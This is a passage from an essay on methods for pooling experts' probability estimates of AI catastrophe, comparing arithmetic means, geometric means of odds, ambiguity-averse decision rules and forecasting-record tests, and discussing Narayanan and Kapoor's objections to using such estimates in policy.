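But Pettigrew and Weisberg also show that evidence from separate samples can favour the arithmetic mean. Suppose two engineers each test 100 components from one production line. One finds 10 faulty and the other finds 1, so they put the chance that the next component is faulty at about 10% and 1%. Together they found 11 faults in 200 components, or 5.5%, which is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 3.2%. Geometric pooling would work well if it were applied to the probabilities each engineer assigns to every possible fault rate, but the resulting probability that the next component is faulty would then be the arithmetic mean or close to it.

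Neither engineer holds a rival theory, so an arithmetic mean can be right even when every expert has sound partial evidence. Experts who estimate AI risk from past cases, such as how often new technologies have led to disaster, are in a similar position if each has studied different cases.

### What the three cards leave open

Log-odds pooling and the arithmetic mean both give the wrong answer in Ord's card game, where two reports of 50% together imply certainty. Sevilla first replied that the example was unusual because the players' beliefs depend on each other in an odd way. He later pointed to a condition Eric Neyman had described, called weak substitutes, under which each further report gives the planner less information than the one before.

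The card game does not meet this condition. Before anyone reports, the third player has a one-in-three chance of holding the king, and the expected squared error of that forecast is 0.222. The first player's report reduces the error to 0.167 and the second player's reduces it to zero, so the second report removes three times as much error as the first.

Expert estimates of AI risk probably satisfy the condition, at least roughly. Survey respondents draw on much the same public evidence, so a planner learns very little from the thousandth answer that wasn't in the first 999. That makes a simple average of some kind reasonable, but it doesn't determine which kind. Sevilla accepted that his evidence couldn't establish when the geometric mean of odds is better, and Elkin and Pettigrew likewise find no pooling strategy that works in every situation.

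### Hedgehogs and foxes

Sevilla proposed choosing the pooling method by the kind of forecaster. He would use the arithmetic mean for "hedgehogs", who reason from one set of assumptions and make no allowance for the others being right. He would use the geometric mean of odds for "foxes", who have considered many arguments, including those of people who disagree with them, and report an all-things-considered view. He offered this with low confidence and called his own argument for using the geometric mean with foxes poor.

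The first half is easier to defend. One researcher might forecast when transformative AI will arrive assuming it will grow out of current methods, and another assuming it will come from emulating human brains. If only one assumption can be true, the mixture reading holds and the arithmetic mean is right.

For foxes, Sevilla argues that a very low estimate is a sign of strong evidence. In his example, an outsider says 10% and an insider has privileged information, and he wants the pooled figure to change noticeably if the insider says 0.01% instead of 0.1%. Mennen objected that a planner who knows the insider is better informed should give the insider more weight under any pooling rule. Sevilla thought his argument held even for two equally knowledgeable experts.

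A simulation by a commenter on Mennen's post gives this some support. In the simulation, the probability of an event starts at 50% and moves at random until the event is settled, and each expert sees it at one random moment. Experts who look later know more, and their probabilities tend to be closer to 0 or 1. The planner doesn't know who looked when, but averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities more influence and so favours the better-informed experts. Log-odds averaging beat the arithmetic mean across a wide range of settings, and its advantage was larger when the probability moved more. Mennen accepted that the model showed a case where log-odds pooling wins for good reasons.

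This argument depends heavily on the starting point of 50%, however. For an AI catastrophe, a planner might think 1% a more natural place to start. The odds at 20% are about 25 times the odds at 1%, and the odds at 0.1% are about a tenth of the odds at 1%. From 1%, the forecaster at 20% has therefore moved further than the forecaster at 0.1% and would need stronger evidence. The case for trusting extreme estimates then no longer favours the low ones.

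### Whether AI risk forecasters are hedgehogs or foxes

In the running example, the planner should use 5.2% if the five forecasters are equally trusted hedgehogs and 0.66% if they are foxes.

Published estimates fit neither description well. AI Impacts asked its respondents for one overall probability, as one would ask a fox, but people filling in a long survey may not have thought much about why others disagree. The 2022 tournament comes closer to Sevilla's ideal because its participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Yet the domain experts' and superforecasters' final estimates of extinction risk from AI by 2100 still differed by a factor of eight. If both groups had fully allowed for the chance that the other was right, their estimates should have moved closer together, so each seems to have largely discounted the other's reasoning, as hedgehogs would.

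Pooling the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel requires both rules, because its scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress are mutually exclusive. A planner could reasonably pool the experts in log-odds within each scenario, but Sevilla's own rule requires an arithmetic mean across scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. The panel's medians for 2100 are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If the planner treats the two scenarios as equally likely and the only possibilities, the weighted mean is 6%.

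The planner may also be unsure whether a panel consists of hedgehogs or foxes. These possibilities are mutually exclusive, so the planner should again average the two pooled figures, weighted by how likely each possibility is. In the running example, an even chance of hedgehogs gives 2.9%, and a one-in-five chance gives 1.6%, more than double the log-odds pool. The average falls below 1% only if the planner puts the chance of hedgehogs under about 7%.

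## The case for calculating under each estimate before averaging

Ord, who defended the arithmetic mean with his choice between 10 and 500, also gave a case where it gives a badly wrong answer. Two experts estimate the chance that an institution will fail in any given year, one at 10% and the other at 0.1%, and the value of a planner's decision is proportional to how long the institution lasts. The arithmetic mean is 5.05% a year, which implies an expected lifespan of 19.8 years. The institution lasts 10 years on average if the first expert is right and 1,000 years if the second is, so with an even chance of each, the expected lifespan is 505 years. The geometric mean of odds, about 1% a year, implies roughly 100 years, which is also far too low.

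Ord advised working out what would happen under each expert's estimate and then averaging the results, instead of taking any mean of the probabilities. This still treats the estimates as a mixture, but it doesn't assume that the quantity at stake is proportional to the probability.

### One formula behind the different means

Let f(p) be the outcome the planner cares about when the probability is p. With weights wᵢ on the experts, the expected outcome is the weighted average of the f(pᵢ). The equivalent probability, p\*, is the single number that would give the same outcome:

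p\* = f⁻¹( w₁f(p₁) + w₂f(p₂) + … + wₙf(pₙ) )

The inverse function f⁻¹ converts an outcome back to the probability that produces it. This works as long as f always rises or always falls as p increases. In Ord's example, f(p) is 1/p and the average outcome is 505 years, so f⁻¹ gives 1/505, or 0.198% a year, which is the harmonic mean of the two estimates.

If f is linear, as when a fixed loss is multiplied by its probability, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It gives the geometric mean of the probabilities only if f is the logarithm of p, and the geometric mean of odds only if f is the log-odds. A planner with a logarithmic f would value every tenfold cut in risk equally. Expected loss is instead proportional to probability, so under the mixture reading, ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no reason to use a geometric mean. This does not refute Sevilla's defence of the geometric mean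 of odds, because he doubts the mixture reading.

The table applies the formula to the five forecasts of the running example, treating them for the moment as annual risks.

| Outcome the planner cares about | f(p) | Equivalent annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in the coming year | p × loss | 5.2% |
| Chance of getting through 50 years | (1 − p)⁵⁰ | 1.3% |
| Log-odds of a catastrophe | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.66% |
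| Expected number of years until a catastrophe | 1/p | 0.045% |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, even though the experts and their weights are the same in every row. Only the first figure is a probability the planner should bet on. Each of the others is a conversion that makes a one-number calculation give the right answer for one purpose.

### Annual risks over many years

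The gap between the rows arises because annual risk compounds over time. In Ord's example, the institution's chance of surviving fifty years is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, if the first expert is right, and 0.999⁵⁰, or 95.1%, if the second is. The average of these two chances is about 48%. Using the mean annual risk of 5.05% instead gives only 7.5%.

The argument from linearity still holds, provided the planner applies it to the right probability. If a catastrophe would cause the same loss whenever it occurred in the next fifty years, the expected loss is proportional to the chance of a catastrophe in that period. The two experts put that chance at 99.5% and 4.9%, and the arithmetic mean is 52.2%. Averaging their annual rates first, then calculating the fifty-year chance, gives 92.5%.

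Applying the annual mean every year is a mistake because it ignores what the planner learns from earlier years. Each year the institution survives is evidence for the second expert, so by Raiffa's rule the planner should shift weight toward that expert.

| Years survived | Weight on the 10% expert | Chance of failure in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
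| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% |

Multiplying the chances of surviving each of the fifty years, with the weights updated every year, gives the same 48%. The risk falls even if the institution never becomes sturdier. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that things with longer pasts have longer futures even under a constant annual risk, as long as the size of that risk is uncertain.

AI risk fits this pattern less well because few people expect the annual risk to be constant. A forecaster who thinks the danger begins when AI systems overtake the best human researchers expects the years before that to be safe. Surviving those years is therefore no evidence against this forecaster, whose weight should stay the same. It is safer to ask experts for the probability over the whole decision period, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, and average their answers.

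The two methods give similar results over short periods but diverge over longer ones. If two estimates of annual risk are 1% and 0.01%, averaging their cumulative probabilities over ten years gives 4.8%, while compounding their mean annual rate gives 4.9%. Over a century, the results are 32% and 40%.

Sevilla thought Ord had the order backwards. He would first pool the experts' views about when the institution will fail, then calculate whatever the planner wants to know, because a list of expected lifespans discards information. But his own preferred method does badly at this. Geometric pooling of the two experts' full distributions over the year of failure gives a constant risk of 5.2% a year and an expected lifespan of 19 years. Pooling their annual risks in log-odds gives about 1% and 96 years. The 19-year figure is so low because the 10% expert gives failure in year 200 a probability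 below one in ten billion, and in a geometric pool such a low probability pulls the result close to zero almost regardless of the other expert's estimate.

Sevilla called this kind of mismatch a strong argument against the geometric mean. He added that the arithmetic mean fails too, since the average of the two distributions does not correspond to any constant annual risk. That seems to be a point in favour of the arithmetic mean, because the planner's annual risk should fall as the years pass, as it does in the table above.

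Calculating under each estimate also has a weakness, because an extremely high or low estimate can dominate the answer. If Ord's second expert says one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the expected lifespan jumps from 505 years to 500 million. Ord treated this as a point in the method's favor, using the example of two surveyors who inspect a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, and the other at one in ten trillion. Ord said you shouldn't sleep there, even though the expected number of nights it will stand is about five trillion.

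A critic replied that no flat on the rental market has either of these probabilities. On this view, the numbers are mainly evidence that the surveyors are unreliable, and the visitor should ignore both and look up how often buildings collapse. There is no such record for AI catastrophes.

Ord later accepted that taking each estimate at face value isn't ideal either. He would use a distribution that also includes probabilities between the experts' estimates. Adding 1% a year as a third, equally likely possibility lowers the expected lifespan in his example from 505 years to 370. He admitted that this advice is too general to offer much guidance without further work.

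### Different policies for low-risk and high-risk worlds

The health economist Bates applied a similar idea to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted on a forum under the username Froolow. Bates wrote it for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, invited challenges to its estimates of AI risk. The essay starts from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six steps, such as developers building powerful AI systems that make their own plans and those systems seeking power in ways nobody intended. Bates asked readers of three online forums for the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps had happened, and received 42 replies.

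Bates then drew one reply at random for each step, multiplied the six numbers, and repeated this 5,000 times, a method borrowed from work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why nobody has seen signs of aliens. The products cluster at low values because a low estimate can reduce a product more than a high one can raise it. For example, four steps at 60%, one at 10% and one at 100% give 1.3%, whereas six steps at 60% give 4.7%. More than half of the simulated products were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that the average describes neither a low-risk nor a high-risk world well.

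High-risk and low-risk worlds call for very different policies. In a high-risk world, Bates would give up many of the economic benefits of advanced AI to prevent a disaster. In a low-risk world, the essay suggests treating AI as governments now treat natural pandemics, with light precautions and a massive response if something goes wrong. Similarly, a house buyer might face a 10% annual fire risk overall, where the true risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician wired the house and 1% otherwise. The house needs rewiring in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

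Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds of the simulated products. Critics in the essay's comments objected to this number most strongly, and the discussion produced several further calculations from the same survey.

| Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pool each step in log-odds, then multiply the six results | 18.7% |
| Take the arithmetic mean of each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
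| Multiply random draws, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then pool in log-odds | 2.3% |
| Multiply random draws, then pool in log-odds | 1.6% |

Under log-odds pooling, the answer changes more than tenfold depending on whether the planner averages before or after multiplying. The order makes almost no difference with the arithmetic mean, because the average of a product of independent numbers equals the product of their averages.

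One critic pointed out that the 1.6% contradicts Bates's own distribution. If 7.6% of the simulated worlds have a risk above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least about 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability. Another critic proposed a bet much like Ord's gamble. The chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bettor either wins $80 or loses $20. The bet gains $5 on average, but someone who used the 9% chance given by the geometric mean of odds would refuse it.

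Both objections are sound if the simulated products are the probabilities of different possible worlds, which is how Bates treats them. Bates answered that the choice of average is secondary, because any average leaves out the distribution a planner needs.

### When the distribution changes the decision

Whether a planner needs the distribution of estimates depends on the choice they face. Sevilla granted that the spread matters to a planner who can learn more before committing. Ord similarly argues in *Broad Timelines* that taking seriously the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive changes what people should do now.

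The distribution also matters if a policy works better in some worlds than in others. Suppose a safety measure costs $150,000 a person, and the planner weights the five forecasts of the running example equally. In the first version below, the measure halves the risk whichever forecast is right. In the second, it removes only a tenth of the risk if the 20% forecast is right, because the danger is much harder to fix in that world.

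| Forecast | Net benefit per person, risk halved everywhere | Net benefit per person, only a tenth removed at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$149,500 | −$149,500 |
| 0.1% | −$145,000 | −$145,000 |
| 1% | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| 5% | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| 20% | +$850,000 | +$50,000 |
| Average | +$111,100 | −$48,900 |

In the first version, the planner could have multiplied half of 5.2% by $10 million, subtracted the cost and reached the same $111,100. In the second, multiplying the average probability by the average effect, a 42% cut, gives a net benefit of about $69,000, so the planner would approve a measure that loses money on average. The planner would see the loss only by calculating the net benefit under each forecast before averaging.

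This is the best case for Bates's approach, but it requires the planner to know what the different "worlds" consist of. The critic who proposed the bet observed that a single 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. The last description makes safety work look nearly useless because the outcome seems already settled, but that follows only if the planner can't affect which world comes about. Suppose that three quarters of experts think it almost impossible to make advanced AI safe. They might be describing a technical fact, or they might expect many poorly funded developers to build it carelessly, which a government could change. We can't tell which they mean from a survey that collects only probabilities.

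The simulation's low-risk worlds also depend heavily on a few respondents and on the model. When Bates reran the simulation without the lowest tenth of answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to around 7%. Bates acknowledged that drawing the six answers independently is wrong if the steps are correlated.

Several critics also objected that Carlsmith's model makes a catastrophe depend on everything going wrong in turn, and that a model with many separate routes to disaster would produce high-risk worlds just as readily. Bates agreed that the structure needed its own analysis but had found no published alternative with numbers. By contrast, Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a different layered model of AI risk and argues that, for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relations between its layers make the probability of doom higher than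 it first seems.

### Geometric means of payoffs

The geometric mean is also used in gambling and finance, for a different purpose. The Kelly criterion sizes bets to maximise the geometric average of a gambler's wealth. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* considers extending this rule to moral decisions and illustrates it with a coin toss. A gambler with $100 gains $50 on heads and loses $40 on tails. The arithmetic average of the two results is $105, so the bet looks good. But if the gambler keeps staking their whole wealth at the same percentages, one head and one tail turn $100 into $90. Over many tosses their wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss, which matches the geometric average of $150 and $60, about $95.

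Harwood assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Harwood's averaging combines the possible payoffs of one gamble, whereas the log-odds pool combines several people's estimates of an event's probability. A planner can choose the two rules separately, so arguments for the Kelly criterion don't support pooling in log-odds. Suppose the future is worth 100 without a catastrophe and 1 with one, and the estimates are the five forecasts of the running example.

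| | Arithmetic average of payoffs | Geometric average of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of opinions (5.2%) | 94.8 | 78.6 |
| Geometric mean of odds (0.66%) | 99.3 | 97.0 |

Here, averaging the payoffs geometrically gives the catastrophe more weight, while pooling the opinions in log-odds gives it less. If the payoff after a catastrophe is 0 instead of 1, the geometric average of the payoffs is 0 at any probability of catastrophe above zero, so the pooling rule makes no difference.

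## The case for extra caution, or for no pooled probability at all

The arithmetic mean in the running example is 5.2%, and it would be the same if all five forecasters had said 5.2%. A planner might feel that these two situations call for different policies. Some economists agree and would let the planner spend more on a risk because experts disagree about it. Some critics of AI forecasting conclude instead that governments should not act on probabilities this scattered.

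### Acting on the worst estimate

A gamble is ambiguous when its probabilities are uncertain, and ambiguity aversion means disliking the gamble more for that reason. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they win on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because they would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance.

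In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that permits such choices, maxmin expected utility. The planner lists the probabilities they find credible, calculates the expected utility of each policy under each one, and judges the policy by its worst result:

value of policy a = the smallest of U₁(a), U₂(a), …, Uₙ(a)

Here Uᵢ(a) is the expected utility of policy a if expert i is right. If the planner does nothing in the running example, the worst case is the 20% forecast, with an expected loss of $2 million per person.

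Under maxmin, the number of experts who hold a view doesn't matter. If twenty more forecasters join the panel and all say 0.01%, the arithmetic mean drops to about 1%, but the maxmin planner still acts on 20%. If one newcomer says 90%, the planner acts on 90%. The planner can exclude that forecaster as not credible, but then the answer depends almost entirely on whom the planner excludes, and maxmin has no rule for choosing.

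### The smooth model

A less drastic rule comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. With weights wᵢ on the experts, it is:

value of policy a = w₁φ(U₁(a)) + w₂φ(U₂(a)) + … + wₙφ(Uₙ(a))

The planner calculates the expected utility under each expert's estimate, transforms each result with an increasing function φ, and takes a weighted average. If φ is linear, this is the mixture reading and the arithmetic mean is right. If φ is concave, bad results count for more than they would in the linear case, and the planner is ambiguity averse. The weights represent the planner's beliefs and φ represents their attitude to ambiguity, so a critic can dispute one without disputing the other.

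One simple φ penalises the square of the expected loss. For a planner with this penalty, the equivalent probability is the root mean square of the five probabilities, which is 9.2% (their squares average 0.00852). Higher powers express more aversion.

| Penalty | Equivalent probability | Equivalent loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss itself (arithmetic mean) | 5.2% | $522,000 |
| Its square | 9.2% | $923,000 |
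| Its fourth power | 13.4% | $1,339,000 |
| Its tenth power | 17.0% | $1,703,000 |
| Worst estimate only (maxmin) | 20% | $2,000,000 |

As the power rises, the result approaches 20%. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the limiting case of their model, with infinite ambiguity aversion.

However, the planner can't simply put 9.2% into an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, because that figure gives the right price only for a policy that removes the whole risk. The next table shows the most a planner would pay per person for smaller cuts in risk, if they add the policy's cost to the expected loss before squaring.

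| Policy | Arithmetic mean | Squared penalty | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the whole risk | $522,000 | $923,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Halves the risk | $261,000 | $580,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Removes a hundredth of the risk | $5,200 | $16,100 | $20,000 |

For the smallest policy, the planner with the squared penalty pays as much as a neutral planner who believes the risk is 16%. Squaring makes an extra dollar of loss matter in proportion to the loss already expected, so a dollar saved if the 20% forecast is right counts 200 times as much as a dollar spent if the 0.1% forecast is right. The right cautious probability therefore depends on the policy, and no single figure can be published and reused.

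The model also assumes that there is a true probability that the planner is unsure about. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the model from conditions on a planner's choices and study the special case of a planner who believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. Nobody can learn the probability of AI catastrophe from repeated trials, because the arrival of advanced AI can't be repeated like draws from an urn.

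### What climate economists did with disagreeing models

Climate economists adopted these rules because they had a similar problem. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, argue that much of the uncertainty about climate change is hard to express as probabilities. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, add that there are many climate models and too little warming so far to determine from the data which one to trust in the long run.

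In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2010), Millner, Dietz and Heal applied the smooth model to the choice of how far to cut emissions. Greater ambiguity aversion could lead to larger or smaller cuts, depending on the details. When they put the smooth model into a standard simulation of the climate and the economy, the value of cutting emissions rose with ambiguity aversion. *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2013) reports that this extra value can be very large in some plausible cases, where ambiguity aversion has an effect on welfare comparable to that of other much-studied settings in such models.

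Caution can favour doing less, as the running example shows. Suppose a safety measure costs $50,000 a person and halves the risk unless the 20% forecast is right, in which case it does nothing. On average it removes $61,100 of expected loss, so a neutral planner adopts it. A planner with the squared penalty refuses, because the measure raises the equivalent loss from $923,000 to $928,000. A maxmin planner also refuses, because the worst case rises from $2 million to $2.05 million. Both planners give the worst world so much weight that they reject protection that fails there, so ambiguity aversion increases safety spending only if the spending works in the most dangerous worlds.

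### Refusing free information

The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein object in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that people who follow such rules will let irrelevant sunk costs sway them and will sometimes avoid information. In an example of how this happens, a third urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown mix, and a correct bet pays $90.

A bet on "black or yellow" wins with 60 balls out of 90, so it is worth $60. A bet on "red or yellow" wins with anything from 30 to 90 balls, so its worst value is $30. A maxmin planner chooses "black or yellow".

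Now somebody draws a ball and offers to tell the planner, for free, whether it is yellow before the planner chooses between red and black. If it is yellow, the planner wins either way. If it isn't, the chance of red is between one third and one, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds. Judging by the worst case again, the planner now chooses red. But this plan wins on red or yellow, which is the bet worth $30 that the planner had rejected. A planner who foresaw this would turn down the free information, and would even pay up to $30 not to hear it. A government that follows maxmin could have the same reason to cancel a study of AI risk.

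Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that information keeps its value under ambiguity, and that the planner is weighing that value against the value of commitment. A planner who could commit to black in advance would lose nothing by receiving the information. Economists have also found a partial fix that makes maxmin consistent over time if the planner knows in advance what information will arrive and when. Neither answer helps much with AI, because governments can rarely bind their successors and nobody knows when the decisive evidence will come.

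The benefits a policy gives up can be ambiguous too. Suppose a pause would remove the risk, but estimates of what each person would lose by going without AI run from $100,000 to $3 million. If the planner measures every outcome against a world with safe AI, the worst loss is $3 million from a pause and $2 million from building, so maxmin favours building. If the planner measures against life today, a pause changes nothing, while building could leave people worse off, so maxmin favours the pause. Expected values give the same ranking from either starting point. Appeals to caution in the debate over AI often depend on such a choice of starting point, which the probabilities do not determine.

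### Probabilities too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, doubt that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are worth pooling. They made the case in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, because governments have to justify costly restrictions to people who disagree. They don't object to forecasting AI extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results. In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, theory or a record of good judgement.

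Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no event has a perfect reference class, but they think human extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than even unusual political events are. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but we can't infer from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

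Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of precedent. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and nuclear test data help them estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and neither has an accepted model.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that without precedent or theory, the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread in the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the chart. The written explanations contained stories about how AI might take over but hardly any quantitative models.

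They argue that a good forecasting record does not justify the numbers, because it comes from other kinds of question and rewards the wrong things. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never states a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions. A judge would need around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster will come out ahead under the logarithmic score, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. If the floor is ε, the forecasts differ on only a fraction ε of questions, and the average gap in scores is about ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. The random variation in scores stays the same, so the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ respectively.

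The numbers are this large partly because of the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score, so overestimates of rare events are detectable in principle. But the questions would have to be independent, resolve soon and resemble AI extinction, and nobody has such a set.

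Their objection applies to every pooling rule. Averaging cancels errors that differ between forecasters but not an error they all share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters share an upward bias, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that there may be reasons for underestimation too, but set these aside because they think those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That is a principle about government, and a planner who gives a missed catastrophe the same standing as a needless restriction has no reason to accept it.

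In a 2026 repost, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They value forecasting in general and object only to forecasts of existential risk. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose work he considers extremely valuable.

### The probability a decision implies

A government that ignores the estimates still has to decide, and its decision can be read as a judgement about the risk. If a measure costs C a person and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L, its costs and benefits are equal at the break-even probability:

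p = C / (r × L)

A measure that costs $50,000 and halves the risk of a $10 million loss breaks even if that risk is 1%. A planner who accepts those three figures and rejects the measure is acting as though the risk were below 1%, even if they never state a probability. A comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter advises planners to work out the thresholds for their decisions first, because a probability of doom matters only for a specific choice. It is often easier to judge whether a risk is above 1% than to estimate its size.

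Narayanan and Kapoor give two answers to the break-even argument. First, in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the other inputs are as uncertain as the probability. Nobody can reliably quantify the benefits that a restriction gives up, and a restriction might even increase the risk, which would make r negative. Second, a government might reject a measure because it infringes people's freedom without adequate justification, and that implies nothing about p. The break-even argument applies only to planners who accept cost-benefit analysis.

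Their other answer is to choose policies that don't depend on the probability. In the running example, a measure that halves the risk for less than $500 a person passes under all five forecasts, so the planner doesn't need to pool them. By Narayanan and Kapoor's stricter standard, a policy should help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Their examples include research on risks, transparency requirements, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds better screening of synthetic DNA orders and security testing for hospitals and power grids, which would help against attackers whether or not they use AI. The economist Nehring, commenting on the dispute about ambiguity, similarly argues that rational choice under ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity.

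But a policy that helps at every probability may be far too small if the probability is high. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, replied that because the risk is uncertain, policies should also be helpful on balance if it is large. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thought that risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same response, an effort to cut them by a few orders of magnitude. That commenter also treats the exact probability as unimportant, but favors a much more drastic policy.

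Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that no option is robust for some choices. They think encouraging competition and the open release of AI models would make society more resilient if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Limiting powerful models to a few developers would have the opposite effects. They recommend pursuing openness cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That advice is sensible if superintelligence is unlikely or will give ample warning, but dangerous if superintelligence is likely and will arrive without ample warning. Their policy on this question therefore depends on a probability as much as anyone else's does.

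## What forecasting records show about pooling rules

Planners who need a pooled probability can check how each rule has performed on questions whose answers are now known. Most tests use the Brier score or the log score, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 (Brier) and 0.22 (log) if the event doesn't happen, and 0.64 and 1.61 if it does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and 0.69 either way.

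### Tests with human forecasters

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremised version of it did best. Extremising multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. This makes sense if forecasters are underconfident, or if each has only part of the evidence, because the group then knows more than its average forecast suggests.

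Sevilla's early post *Aggregating forecasts* gives a range of 1.16 to 3.92 for the best extremising factor. A pooled probability of 20% becomes 17% with the lower factor and 0.4% with the higher one. Satopää and colleagues fitted the factor to the same questions they scored it on, which inflates the measured accuracy of the extremised version but not that of the plain geometric mean of odds.

An experiment by David Seaver (1978) found little difference between the rules. He had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and their probabilities lay between 5% and 95%. Sevilla later simulated panels of ten forecasters and found that when individual forecasts run from about 10% to 90%, the two rules typically give results within three percentage points of each other. Seaver's questions were therefore unlikely to distinguish between the rules.

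Simon M, a commenter on Sevilla's recommendation, ran a larger test on 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events. Each question typically had about 80 forecasters. Sevilla reran the calculation on 899 questions and added extremised versions, choosing the factor that gave roughly the best log score. His scores, shown below, are within 0.001 of Simon M's for the rules both tested.

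| Pooling rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremised | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |

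The geometric mean of odds beats the arithmetic mean by 5–7% in every column. But weighting recent forecasts more heavily improves the arithmetic mean's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric mean of odds. Simon M also concluded from his own figures that the weights matter more than the pooling rule.

Mennen argued that the geometric mean does better because averaging log-odds gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities, which helps whenever forecasters are underconfident. Any other method that makes the result more extreme would also help, so he expected the arithmetic mean to do as well once it was extremised by the right amount. The table mostly supports him on the Brier score, where the gap shrinks to 0.001, but some of the gap in the log score remains.

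Metaculus forecasters were underconfident by 22% before 2020, on the site's own measure, but by only 4% afterwards. On the 330 most recent questions in Simon M's data, the geometric mean of odds still had the best Brier score, 0.090 against 0.094. He advised against extremising in future, because a factor that corrects past underconfidence will overcorrect once forecasters have improved. When he chose the extremising factor from the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones, it performed almost the same as the median and the plain geometric mean of odds.

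Metaculus forecasters also tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve "yes". Simon M found that the geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling, scored slightly better than the geometric mean of odds. That advantage disappeared when Sevilla reversed every question, so that "yes" became "no". The unrescaled mean had scored better only because it gives lower numbers. When most forecasts are below 50%, the geometric mean of odds also gives lower numbers than the arithmetic mean, so the forecasters' bias may account for part of its advantage over the arithmetic mean.

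### Extremising away from what?

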